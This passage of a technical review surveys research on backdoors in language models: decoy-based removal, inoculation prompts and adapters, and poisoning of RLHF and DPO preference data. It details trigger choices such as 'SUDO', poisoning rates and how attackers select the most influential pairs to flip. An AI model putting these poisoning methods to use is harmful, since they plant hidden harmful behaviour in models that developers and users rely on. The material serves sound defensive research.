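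MB-Defense doesn't require such a guess, and its random words worked against both the rudeness and refusal backdoors, possibly because both act on ordinary instructions, the kind of prompt used in its second stage. In the cross-task test, the removal stage trained the model to answer harmless prompts normally, which gave it little practice in refusing harmful ones. The two methods may therefore differ more in whether the removal data resemble the inputs the attacker cares about than in what the decoy does.

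### Shared machinery or similar outputs

The similarity between backdoors could simply reflect similar outputs. At the last token of the prompt, the later layers are already computing the answer. If two triggers both turn a refusal into compliance, they will affect those layers in similar ways even if the model detects them by separate means. Lamparth and Reuel found that early layers mattered most for the backdoors they studied, but Iwahana and colleagues found consistently high similarity only from the middle layers onward.

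Iwahana and colleagues tested this objection in two ways on Llama, using two inserted strings as triggers. They first looked for prompts where the two triggers led to clearly different answers. Only 4 of 99 qualified, and on those 4 the trigger-activated changes were still similar. In the example they print, however, one answer describes a harmful script and the other contains code for it, so the model complied both times.

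They then compared the backdoors with an adversarial suffix, a string optimized to make a model comply without any poisoning. On 16 prompts where all three produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. This is better evidence that similar outputs don't fully explain the resemblance. But the model learned both triggers in the same training run from similar data, which could make them alike even if they have nothing in common with a backdoor planted by someone else.

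Kim and Lee's measurements are also ambiguous. They calculated how much of a decoy's effect on the last layer's representation lies along the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger moves it. An average of 30% did for rudeness and 38% for refusals, compared with about 0.1% or less for random directions. But harmless text could overlap about as much as the decoys. In the rudeness test with a rare token, the decoys overlapped with the attacker's trigger by 43%, and the meaningless string "zxfv" by 47%. For the syntactic trigger, the decoys did overlap more than a harmless paraphrase (29% versus 16%).

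Backdoors with different outputs provide a better test. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing either a backdoor that switched the output to German or one that changed its letter case also suppressed a backdoor that switched the output to French. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect. French text and lowercase English have little in common, so similar outputs can't easily explain this result.

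Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. All eight triggers have the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove indirectly. On Llama-3.1-8B, they still worked almost every time after other kinds of backdoors were removed.

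MB-Defense plants its decoys in the same training run that contains the attacker's data, as Iwahana and colleagues did in their main tests. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied only decoys planted in models that already had a backdoor. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that can call tools, for example to delete files or transfer money. The decoy always had a different trigger and a different action from the original backdoor. In the 100 experiments where the decoy took hold, planting it had these effects on the original:

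| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Original trigger still recognized, but original action gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 cases in the second row, the attacker's trigger now set off the decoy's action at least half the time. The decoy's action should therefore be harmless, in case the removal stage fails.

Huang and colleagues then removed the decoy by training the agent to carry out the user's task normally when the decoy trigger appeared. This left the original backdoor with an ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, although the original backdoor had fully survived planting in few of those runs. The result is more encouraging than the cross-task result because the defender hadn't guessed the attacker's action. But in all the backdoors, the agent announced that it had detected a trigger and then called a tool, and real attacks might have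 less in common with a decoy. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how many backdoors the same amount of clean training would have erased.

A decoy can work even if backdoors merge only because their outputs are similar. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), which presents another plant-and-remove method, attributes the merging to "answer overwriting", in which strong training on the decoys makes unknown triggers produce the decoys' response too. The backdoors become similar inside the model because they now share an output. Correcting that response then corrects it for every trigger that produces it.

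On this account, the defense depends on the attacker's trigger coming to produce the decoy's response, which an attacker could try to prevent. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They argue that it would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the removal stage, but they accept that an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal effects differ from the decoy's. Choosing a behavior the defender doesn't expect might be enough, since in their cross-task test the defense left ASR at 48% or more even though the attacker hadn't adapted to it.

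## Inoculation prompts and adapters

Inoculation prompting, like a decoy backdoor, adds developer-chosen text to the training data, in this case an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message, and then fine-tune as usual. The developer leaves the instruction out once the model is in use. If training has tied the behavior to the instruction, the behavior should disappear with it.

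In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalize instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Filtering the data could not have separated the two traits, because every answer had both.

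### Why asking for a behavior can suppress it

The push toward a training token is 1 minus the probability the model gives it. An instruction can raise that probability, much as the weak partner does in product-of-experts training. Suppose a model would begin an insecure line of code 1% of the time by default, but 80% of the time when the system prompt includes an instruction to write insecure code. The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.20 with it. Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the instruction already accounts for the behavior, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general.

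Unlike the weak partner, which is a separate model, an instruction acts through the main model's own weights. If training still pushes the model toward the bad behavior, the model can learn to misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction.

Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by first training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then fine-tuned it on German answers only. When the system prompt during fine-tuning was neutral, the model began answering in German as Bob too. When the prompt was "You are Alice", it did not, since it already answered in German as Alice. Without the first stage, fine-tuning with "You are Alice" no longer prevented German answers as Bob. The effect was weaker in another version where Alice was associated with capital letters, so the explanation may be incomplete.

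Small differences in wording can also matter more than we would expect from the explanation. In tests with insecure code, calling the assistant "malicious" almost eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, but "You are evil" was much less effective.

### Two tests against backdoors

For the backdoor test, Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 coding requests that had a marker string and insecure answers with 6,000 that had no marker and secure answers. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 learned to often give misaligned answers to general questions when the marker was present, and aligned answers otherwise.

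They then tried five system prompts. One described an assistant that is malicious only when the exact marker appears and helpful otherwise, which greatly weakened the trigger. The defense still worked when the prompt mentioned only "an unusual token", and when it described such a token as triggering an "unusual behaviour" instead of malice. Two prompts that mentioned no trigger did much less. One called the assistant malicious and evil, and the other announced that fine-tuning would give it an unusual behavior.

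A likely reason is that the model learns from the data to depend on the marker, and a prompt that describes malicious behavior on every input doesn't account for this. That prompt is also wrong for the 6,000 secure examples, which train the model to disregard it unless the marker is present. The conditional prompts are accurate for both halves of the data, so a developer can add one to every example without knowing which are poisoned.

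The defender still has to guess what kind of trigger the attacker chose. "An unusual token" describes a marker string well, but not a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic. The experiment also used a high poisoning rate, with the trigger in half of the data. It measured misaligned answers to general questions, but not whether the marker still produced insecure code. It seems quite possible that it did, because in three other experiments, which had no trigger, inoculated models kept the narrow behavior in their training data even after the prompt was removed.

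*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a much rarer backdoor. The dataset had 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which became the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question included that instruction.

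Dubiński and colleagues inoculated with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which mentions neither the format nor the person. Of ten models trained this way, four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. The prompt failed completely in one of the other three, and they left that model out of their further analysis. Broader misalignment with the trigger present fell less, from 11% to 6%.

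### The behavior returns under other prompts

When Dubiński and colleagues put the training prompt back, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the models without inoculation. Similar wording could have the same effect. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates.

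All of these tests included the formatting trigger, and without it the models behaved normally. Inoculation had therefore replaced a one-part trigger with a two-part trigger: the format and a suitable system prompt. The two-part trigger is harder to set off by accident, but also harder to find. A developer who tested the format with no system prompt would see almost no sign of the backdoor, even though customers often write their own system prompts.

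The prompt's wording affects how far the problem spreads. With another inoculation prompt, an instruction to answer as a famous 20th-century person might have, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar prompts. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which of two prompts is better.

The same weakness appears without a planted trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code didn't do so under the same prompts. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could have this effect.

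Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its responses to particular contexts, and that inoculation mostly reduces the general change. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this idea. It reports that the prompts that revive a behavior most strongly have internal representations closest to those of the training context. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the prompts that best suppressed misalignment became the strongest triggers for it.

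Using an invented word instead of ordinary language doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) labeled unsafe training examples with a new token. Every test prompt that resembled the training prompts raised misalignment, even though none contained the token.

The effect of an inoculation prompt can depend on who wrote the training answers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Harmless variants of the prompt had no effect when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers. This may help explain why Anthropic reported a 75 to 90% reduction in misalignment when it used inoculation in reinforcement learning,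 where a model learns from its own answers. Untrusted fine-tuning data is a harder case because the answers come from strangers.

Reasoning text in the training data also reduced misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4% in the original trivia experiment and 3.1% when the answers included the reasoning of the model that wrote them. It rose only to 6.3% when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept those answers, so something else about the data must have contributed.

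### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a LoRA module that produces the unwanted behavior directly. The method has three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted behavior.
2. Freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task data.
3. Discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

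In the second step, a layer computes

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x

where only B₂ and A₂ change. The deployed layer computes (W + B₂A₂)x. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted behavior, so the second has less need to learn it. Unlike a honeypot, an inoculation adapter requires examples of the behavior in advance.

In one of nine experiments, Riché and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn French without becoming misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary English conversations whose answers another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The model fine-tuned with this adapter was less misaligned than one fine-tuned with the best of three inoculation prompts, and it used French about as often.

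Across all nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted behavior but kept less of the wanted behavior than inoculation prompting. Two variants add trainable gates that reduce the first adapter's effect on some inputs. They retained more of the wanted behavior but suppressed less of the unwanted behavior. Riché and colleagues caution that the uncertainty is too large to tell how much the adapters improve on the best earlier methods.

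Adapters have the clearest advantage over inoculation prompts for behaviors that a model can't or won't produce on request. An instruction to write hate speech has little effect on a model that refuses, so it can't account for hate speech in the data. In another experiment, the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't use when asked. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. The model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher when trained with any of the three adapter versions, even though it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

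Adapters also address the problem raised by Dubiński and colleagues, because training involves no special sentence that the model could tie the behavior to. Riché and colleagues tested prompts that negated an inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Fewer of these prompts unexpectedly triggered the behavior with the basic adapter than with inoculation prompting, and their effect was much weaker. Several still triggered it in the variant with gates on both adapters.

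None of the nine experiments had a planted trigger. The basic adapter would probably face the same difficulty as an unconditional prompt, since it promotes the unwanted behavior on both clean and poisoned examples. A gate might learn to switch the adapter on only when the trigger appears, and the developer would then discard the gate and what it had learned. That experiment would be promising, but the defender would still have to guess the attacker's behavior well enough to collect examples of it.

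### Treating clean and suspect examples differently

If every training example carries the same inoculation prompt, no example shows the wanted behavior without it. The wanted behavior can then become tied to the prompt too. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation, which starts from a small set of examples that the developer is confident are clean:

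1. Repeat the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training run.
2. Give them varied system prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behavior. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and others request the opposite or tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt.
3. Put the inoculation prompt on all the remaining examples.
4. Fine-tune, then deploy the model without the added prompts.

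The tests covered six pairs of wanted and unwanted behaviors, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only 5% of the distinct examples were clean, and the rest showed both behaviors. The table compares the method with plain inoculation on every example. Scores run from 0 to 100. Scores for unwanted behavior are averages over six kinds of system prompt that don't request it.

| Unwanted behavior | Unwanted, plain | Unwanted, stratified | Unwanted, all-clean data | Wanted, plain | Wanted, stratified |
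|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Reckless financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all six cases and preserved more of the wanted behavior in five. It also lowered misalignment on general questions, for example from 29.3% to 10.6% after training on the medical data. Plain inoculation with the same repetition of clean examples did worse on average, so the repetition doesn't explain the whole gain.

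A developer who has a trusted clean set could also train on that set alone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this with 250 examples, repeated about 20 times. On average, the models showed less of the unwanted behavior than with stratified inoculation, but also somewhat less of the wanted behavior. In the financial test, 287 of 600 answers were too garbled to score. Including the suspect data therefore has some benefit, though not a large one in these tests.

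The two kinds of sorting error have very different effects. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured these effects by replacing some responses in the clean group with bad ones, or some in the suspect group with clean ones. The table shows the average score for unwanted behavior.

| Share of the group swapped | Bad examples in the clean group | Clean examples in the suspect group | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
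| None | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 | 52.1 |

A 5% error in the clean group, or about 12 bad examples out of 250, each repeated five times, raised the score by 7 points. Putting clean examples in the suspect group did almost no harm. The developer should therefore call an example clean only when very sure, which is easier than finding all the poison. However, the errors in this test were random, whereas clean-label poison would pass a careful check more often than chance and then be repeated five times.

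Stratified inoculation probably would not stop a rare backdoor. The unwanted behavior in these tests appeared in 95% of the distinct examples and needed no trigger. In a poisoned dataset, the trusted examples wouldn't contain the trigger, so the inoculation prompt would have to describe the trigger in some way, as in the experiment by Tan and colleagues.

### Weakening the prompt or locking it

Stratified inoculation makes the behavior less likely to appear under unrelated prompts, but the training prompt still triggers it. In the test with capital letters, using that prompt brought the score back to 90.6. Added clean data can turn an inoculation prompt into a trigger, and the clean examples here may strengthen the link between the training prompt and the behavior by teaching the model not to show the behavior under other prompts.

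Dymkiewicz and colleagues offer two remedies. The first replaces some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean versions. The unwanted behavior under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers replaced, so replacing half of them cut it by about half. This remedy requires the developer to have clean versions of the bad answers, but the developer may not be able to tell which answers are bad.

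The second remedy adds a password to the inoculation prompt and trains the model to behave well when the password is missing or wrong. In the medical test, the harm score was 97 with the prompt and the correct password, and 32 with the prompt alone. A company could delete the password from incoming messages. But the password raised the score to 55 under an ordinary system prompt, so it had become a fairly strong trigger by itself.

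Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried to repeat one of Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiments to see whether stratification helped. The harmless test prompt produced 5 misaligned answers out of 742 with plain inoculation and 6 out of 731 with stratified inoculation, too few to tell the methods apart.

Another option is to remove the prompt's effect after training, as one would remove a decoy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it does without the prompt. The developer knows this trigger exactly. Similar, opposite and apparently unrelated prompts that can revive the same behavior are harder to deal with, because their range is unknown.

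## Backdoors from poisoned preference data

Instruction data contain answers for the model to copy, whereas preference data only record which of two answers to a prompt is better. An attacker can therefore poison preference data without writing any new answers, by adding a trigger to some prompts and marking the worse answer to each as the better one. How well this works depends on how the developer uses the preferences to train the model.

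### Two ways to train on preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model r, which gives each answer a score, with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one. In the second stage, the language model π writes its own answers to a set of prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the model to maximize

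E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model as it was before this stage and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The probabilities that maximize this objective are

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

so a high reward multiplies whatever probability the model already gave to an answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the reward model's loss gives

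L = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)]

The margin m measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

### What one flipped pair does

Suppose a pair contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The correct label marks the refusal as preferred, and the flipped label marks the harmful answer as preferred. Let d be how much training has raised log [π(refusal)/π(harmful answer)]. The margin m is βd with the correct label and −βd with the flipped one, and the loss pushes the model toward the preferred response with strength β(1 − σ(m)). The table shows this strength for β = 0.1.

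| What the model has learned | Push toward refusal, correct label | Push toward harmful answer, flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (d = 0) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| To refuse (d = 20) | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| To comply (d = −20) | 0.088 | 0.012 |

The two pushes in each row add up to β, which is 0.1 here, so flipping a label shifts the total push by 0.1 whatever the model has learned. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that a flip shifts the gradient by a constant in log-linear models, where each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In a neural network, the effect of a flip on the weights also depends on the weights' current values.

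Once a model has learned to refuse, a flipped pair pushes about seven times as hard as a correct one. Even so, a few flips without a trigger do little damage. If 5% of the labels on similar requests are wrong, the opposing pushes balance when 0.95(1 − σ(m)) = 0.05σ(m), or m = 2.9, which still strongly favors refusing. Adding a trigger to the flipped pairs removes most of the opposition from the correct pairs, as it does in instruction tuning, because the correct pairs don't contain the trigger.

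### From the reward model to the language model

In RLHF, the flipped pairs train the reward model, and the language model learns only from the reward model's scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how much of a backdoor survives this second step, using a trigger meant to make a model comply with any harmful request. They took about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, added the word "SUDO" to a random share of the prompts, and swapped the labels on those pairs. The table shows how often a reward model based on Llama 2 7B scored the safer answer higher.

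| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model that reversed all its judgments when the trigger was present would score about 27% on triggered inputs. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, moved the model two thirds of the way to that complete reversal without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

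The language model was much harder to corrupt. After PPO, Rando and Tramèr compared its answers to 224 harmful prompts with and without the trigger. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs (roughly 2,100) were poisoned.

One reason may be that accuracy ignores the size of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the language model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time before PPO, and β is 0.1. If the corrupted reward model scores the harmful answer 0.2 higher than the refusal, the best policy under the formula above complies 7% of the time. With a difference of 0.5, it complies 60% of the time. The table counts both differences as the same error. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's mistakes grew more confident as the poisoning rate rose.

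The attacker also can't control what the language model writes during PPO. The corrupted reward model can reinforce the backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger and the language model produces a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO. If the developer took prompts from another source, few or none would contain the trigger, but Rando and Tramèr didn't test this.

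The threshold can be lower than 5%. At 3%, the attack worked when PPO made two passes over the prompts instead of one, though less well than at 5%. It also worked at 3% when all the poisoned pairs concerned murder, but that backdoor generalized poorly to other harmful topics.

With 5 or 10% poison, PPO also made the backdoor generalize to new prompts. It didn't generalize when Rando and Tramèr trained a model only to imitate the preferred answers. Their pipeline was fragile, however. In the published samples, both models trained with 10% poison responded with only an ellipsis to harmful prompts that lacked the trigger.

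Researchers have also damaged newer reward models with flipped labels. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and used the models' internal features to find the pairs that most strongly favored safe answers. Flipping the labels on a small share of these pairs substantially lowered the reward models' safety scores but barely changed their chat scores. The attack had no trigger, so a developer who ran a safety test would see the damage. Shi and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrupted rewards.

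### Promoting a brand, and keeping the datasets apart

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked both stages at once to make a model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative tone in answers to any prompt. The experiment shows how the two stages reinforce each other, although the behavior is not a backdoor in the strict sense because it needs no trigger.

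They added pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned the entity in the wanted tone, and pairs that penalized the opposite tone. These made up 1% of the pairs in a Reddit dataset and 4.6% in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also added the wanted answers to the ordinary fine-tuning data, at rates of 5.1% and 2.3% respectively. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model had 11 billion, and both were from the FLAN-T5 family.

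Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model then trains on the chosen answers. In 18 of 24 combinations of entity, tone and dataset, the share of answers the attacker wanted rose with each of the three rounds and ended above 10%. With a positive tone, the final model mentioned the entity in at least 95% of its answers for all six entities on the Anthropic data and four of six on the Reddit data. Negative mentions were harder to teach, and five of those attacks ended at 3% or less.

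A short calculation shows why the answers need to be present in both places. If 5.3% of the model's answers mention the entity, and the reward model always picks such an answer when one appears among 32 samples, then 1 − 0.947³² ≈ 82% of the chosen answers mention the entity. If only 0.1% of the model's answers mention it, about 3% of the chosen answers do. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model mentioned the entity in the intended tone more than 5.3% of the time before the first round.

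This suggests taking the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from different sources as a defense. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by having a clean reward model choose among answers from the poisoned language model. After ordinary fine-tuning or one round of best-of-N, the clean reward model seldom chose an answer with the entity. It often chose such an answer only when most of the answers contained the entity.

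The researchers didn't retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices, and they didn't test the opposite case, in which only the reward model is poisoned. In that case, they expect the attack to work mainly with entities that the clean language model already mentions often. The result could be different for a rare trigger, because the attacker only needs to change the model's behavior on prompts that contain it. Using separate data sources for the language model and the reward model also doesn't help if the same attacker has contributed to both.

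### DPO and the choice of pairs

DPO has no second stage in which the poison could weaken. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, reported that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to plant a backdoor. Like Rando and Tramèr, they used Anthropic's harmlessness data and combined a trigger with swapped labels. To choose which pairs to poison, they first trained a model with DPO on clean data and ranked all the pairs by the margin m that this model had learned. They then poisoned the pairs with the largest margins, the ones that had moved the clean model furthest toward the safe answer.

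The table shows results after five passes over the data. The score is the increase in harmfulness when the trigger is present, as measured by a clean reward model on 200 prompts.

| Model | Random, 0.5% | Selected, 0.5% | Selected, 1% | Random, 4% | Random, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

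Random flips at 0.5% had no effect on any of the models. Selected flips at that rate had an effect, but the claim that they match random flips at 4 to 5% fits Llama 2 best. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had about half the effect of 4% random poison, and 1% had a similar or larger effect. On Llama 2, the attack also needed long training. When GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of that model's answers from 1 to 5, the 0.5% attack scored 3.4 after five passes. After two passes it scored 2.1, compared with 2.0 for random flips. On Gemma, the attack was about as strong after two passes as after five, as measured by the clean reward model.

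The selection method requires the finished dataset and a model similar to the one under attack. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, but Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of either model. An attacker who publishes a dataset could meet both requirements more easily than an annotator who sees a few prompts at a time.

Pathmanathan and colleagues confirmed that a trigger reduces the amount of poisoned data an attack needs. To cause comparable harm without a trigger, an attacker had to flip the preference labels in about 25% of the data when choosing which examples to flip, and about 50% when flipping at random.

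Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger, even though Yang and colleagues found that each flip then pushes less. A lower β also lets the push last longer. For the margin to reach 2, d has to change by 4 when β is 0.5 but by 20 when β is 0.1. Pathmanathan and colleagues also used an optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, which would offset much of the reduction in the push.

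Existing filters caught little of this poison. In tests with 5% of the pairs poisoned, removing the 10% with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether random or selected. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poison but did poorly against random flips. Clustering by gradient worked well against poisoned instruction data that all ended with the same sentence, but it did not usefully separate flipped pairs from clean ones, possibly because flipped pairs have no such sentence in common.

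### Differences between models, triggers and goals

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran one DPO attack on 22 models, and the results varied so much that we can learn little about DPO in general from a single experiment. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data so that the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured success as the rate at which the poisoned model mentioned the entity minus the rate for a clean model. Averaged over the four entities, success ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B, and larger models were not consistently safer. The entity mattered just as much within one model, since the attack on Llama 2 7B scored 4 points with Tesla and 96 with Trump.

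Changing only the trigger had a similarly large effect in the Tesla attack:

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |

Triggers that fit poorly with the surrounding text generally worked better. A word like "please" also occurs in clean prompts, so the clean pairs may weaken its link to the attacker's answer. Replacing DPO with another preference loss made much less difference than replacing the trigger.

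Fu and colleagues' fitted curve implies that a little poison changes a model only slightly, though they conclude from it that the change can be dramatic. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the curve is log f = 143r − 7.4, where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoning rate. It predicts that mentions rise from 0.06% with no poison to only 0.12% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and then to about 4.5% at 3%. The formula can't hold at high rates, where it predicts frequencies above 100%.

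Their second attack swapped the labels on 5% of another dataset to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty fell by at most 12. Triggers that were not in the data could also activate the backdoor. In one test, the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B then gave equally unhelpful answers for 2026, and normal ones for 2020.

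In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still rarely act on it. They used questions about AI as the trigger. In 10% of the training pairs, the preferred answer was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negative stance.

| Model | Poisoned pairs with preferred answer more likely, before DPO | After DPO | ASR before DPO | ASR after DPO |
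|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO rewards a difference between two answers and doesn't directly make either one likely. Suppose the slanted answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the neutral one with ten in a million. If training divides the first by 10 and the second by 1,000, the slanted answer becomes ten times as likely as the neutral one, but the model will almost never write either. Poisoned instruction data doesn't have this problem, because training on it directly raises the probability of the attacker's answer.

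### Whether DPO is more fragile than RLHF

The best-known estimates of how much preference data an attacker must poison are 5% for RLHF and 0.5% for DPO, but the first is for randomly chosen examples and the second is for examples the attacker selected. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the lower figure as a sign that DPO is "surprisingly susceptible". With randomly chosen examples, however, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison about 4 to 5% of the data for DPO as well. In the most direct comparison available, they also trained models with PPO and DPO on the same data, with 10% poisoned at random, and the two backdoors were about equally strong.

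DPO may still be more vulnerable to an attacker who can choose which pairs to poison. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness, the reward model was no easier to corrupt overall than when they poisoned random pairs. Training length could explain part of the gap between DPO and PPO for some models. They made only one or two passes with PPO, and on Llama 2 and Mistral, the DPO attack with selected pairs and 0.5% of the data poisoned was much weaker after two passes than after five.

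The studies also differ in what counts as success. Rando and Tramèr aimed for compliance with any harmful request, Fu and colleagues for a single word, and Wu and colleagues for a slanted opinion. All the language models date from 2024 or earlier. The main experiments varied the share of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so they don't show whether the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, as it does in instruction tuning.

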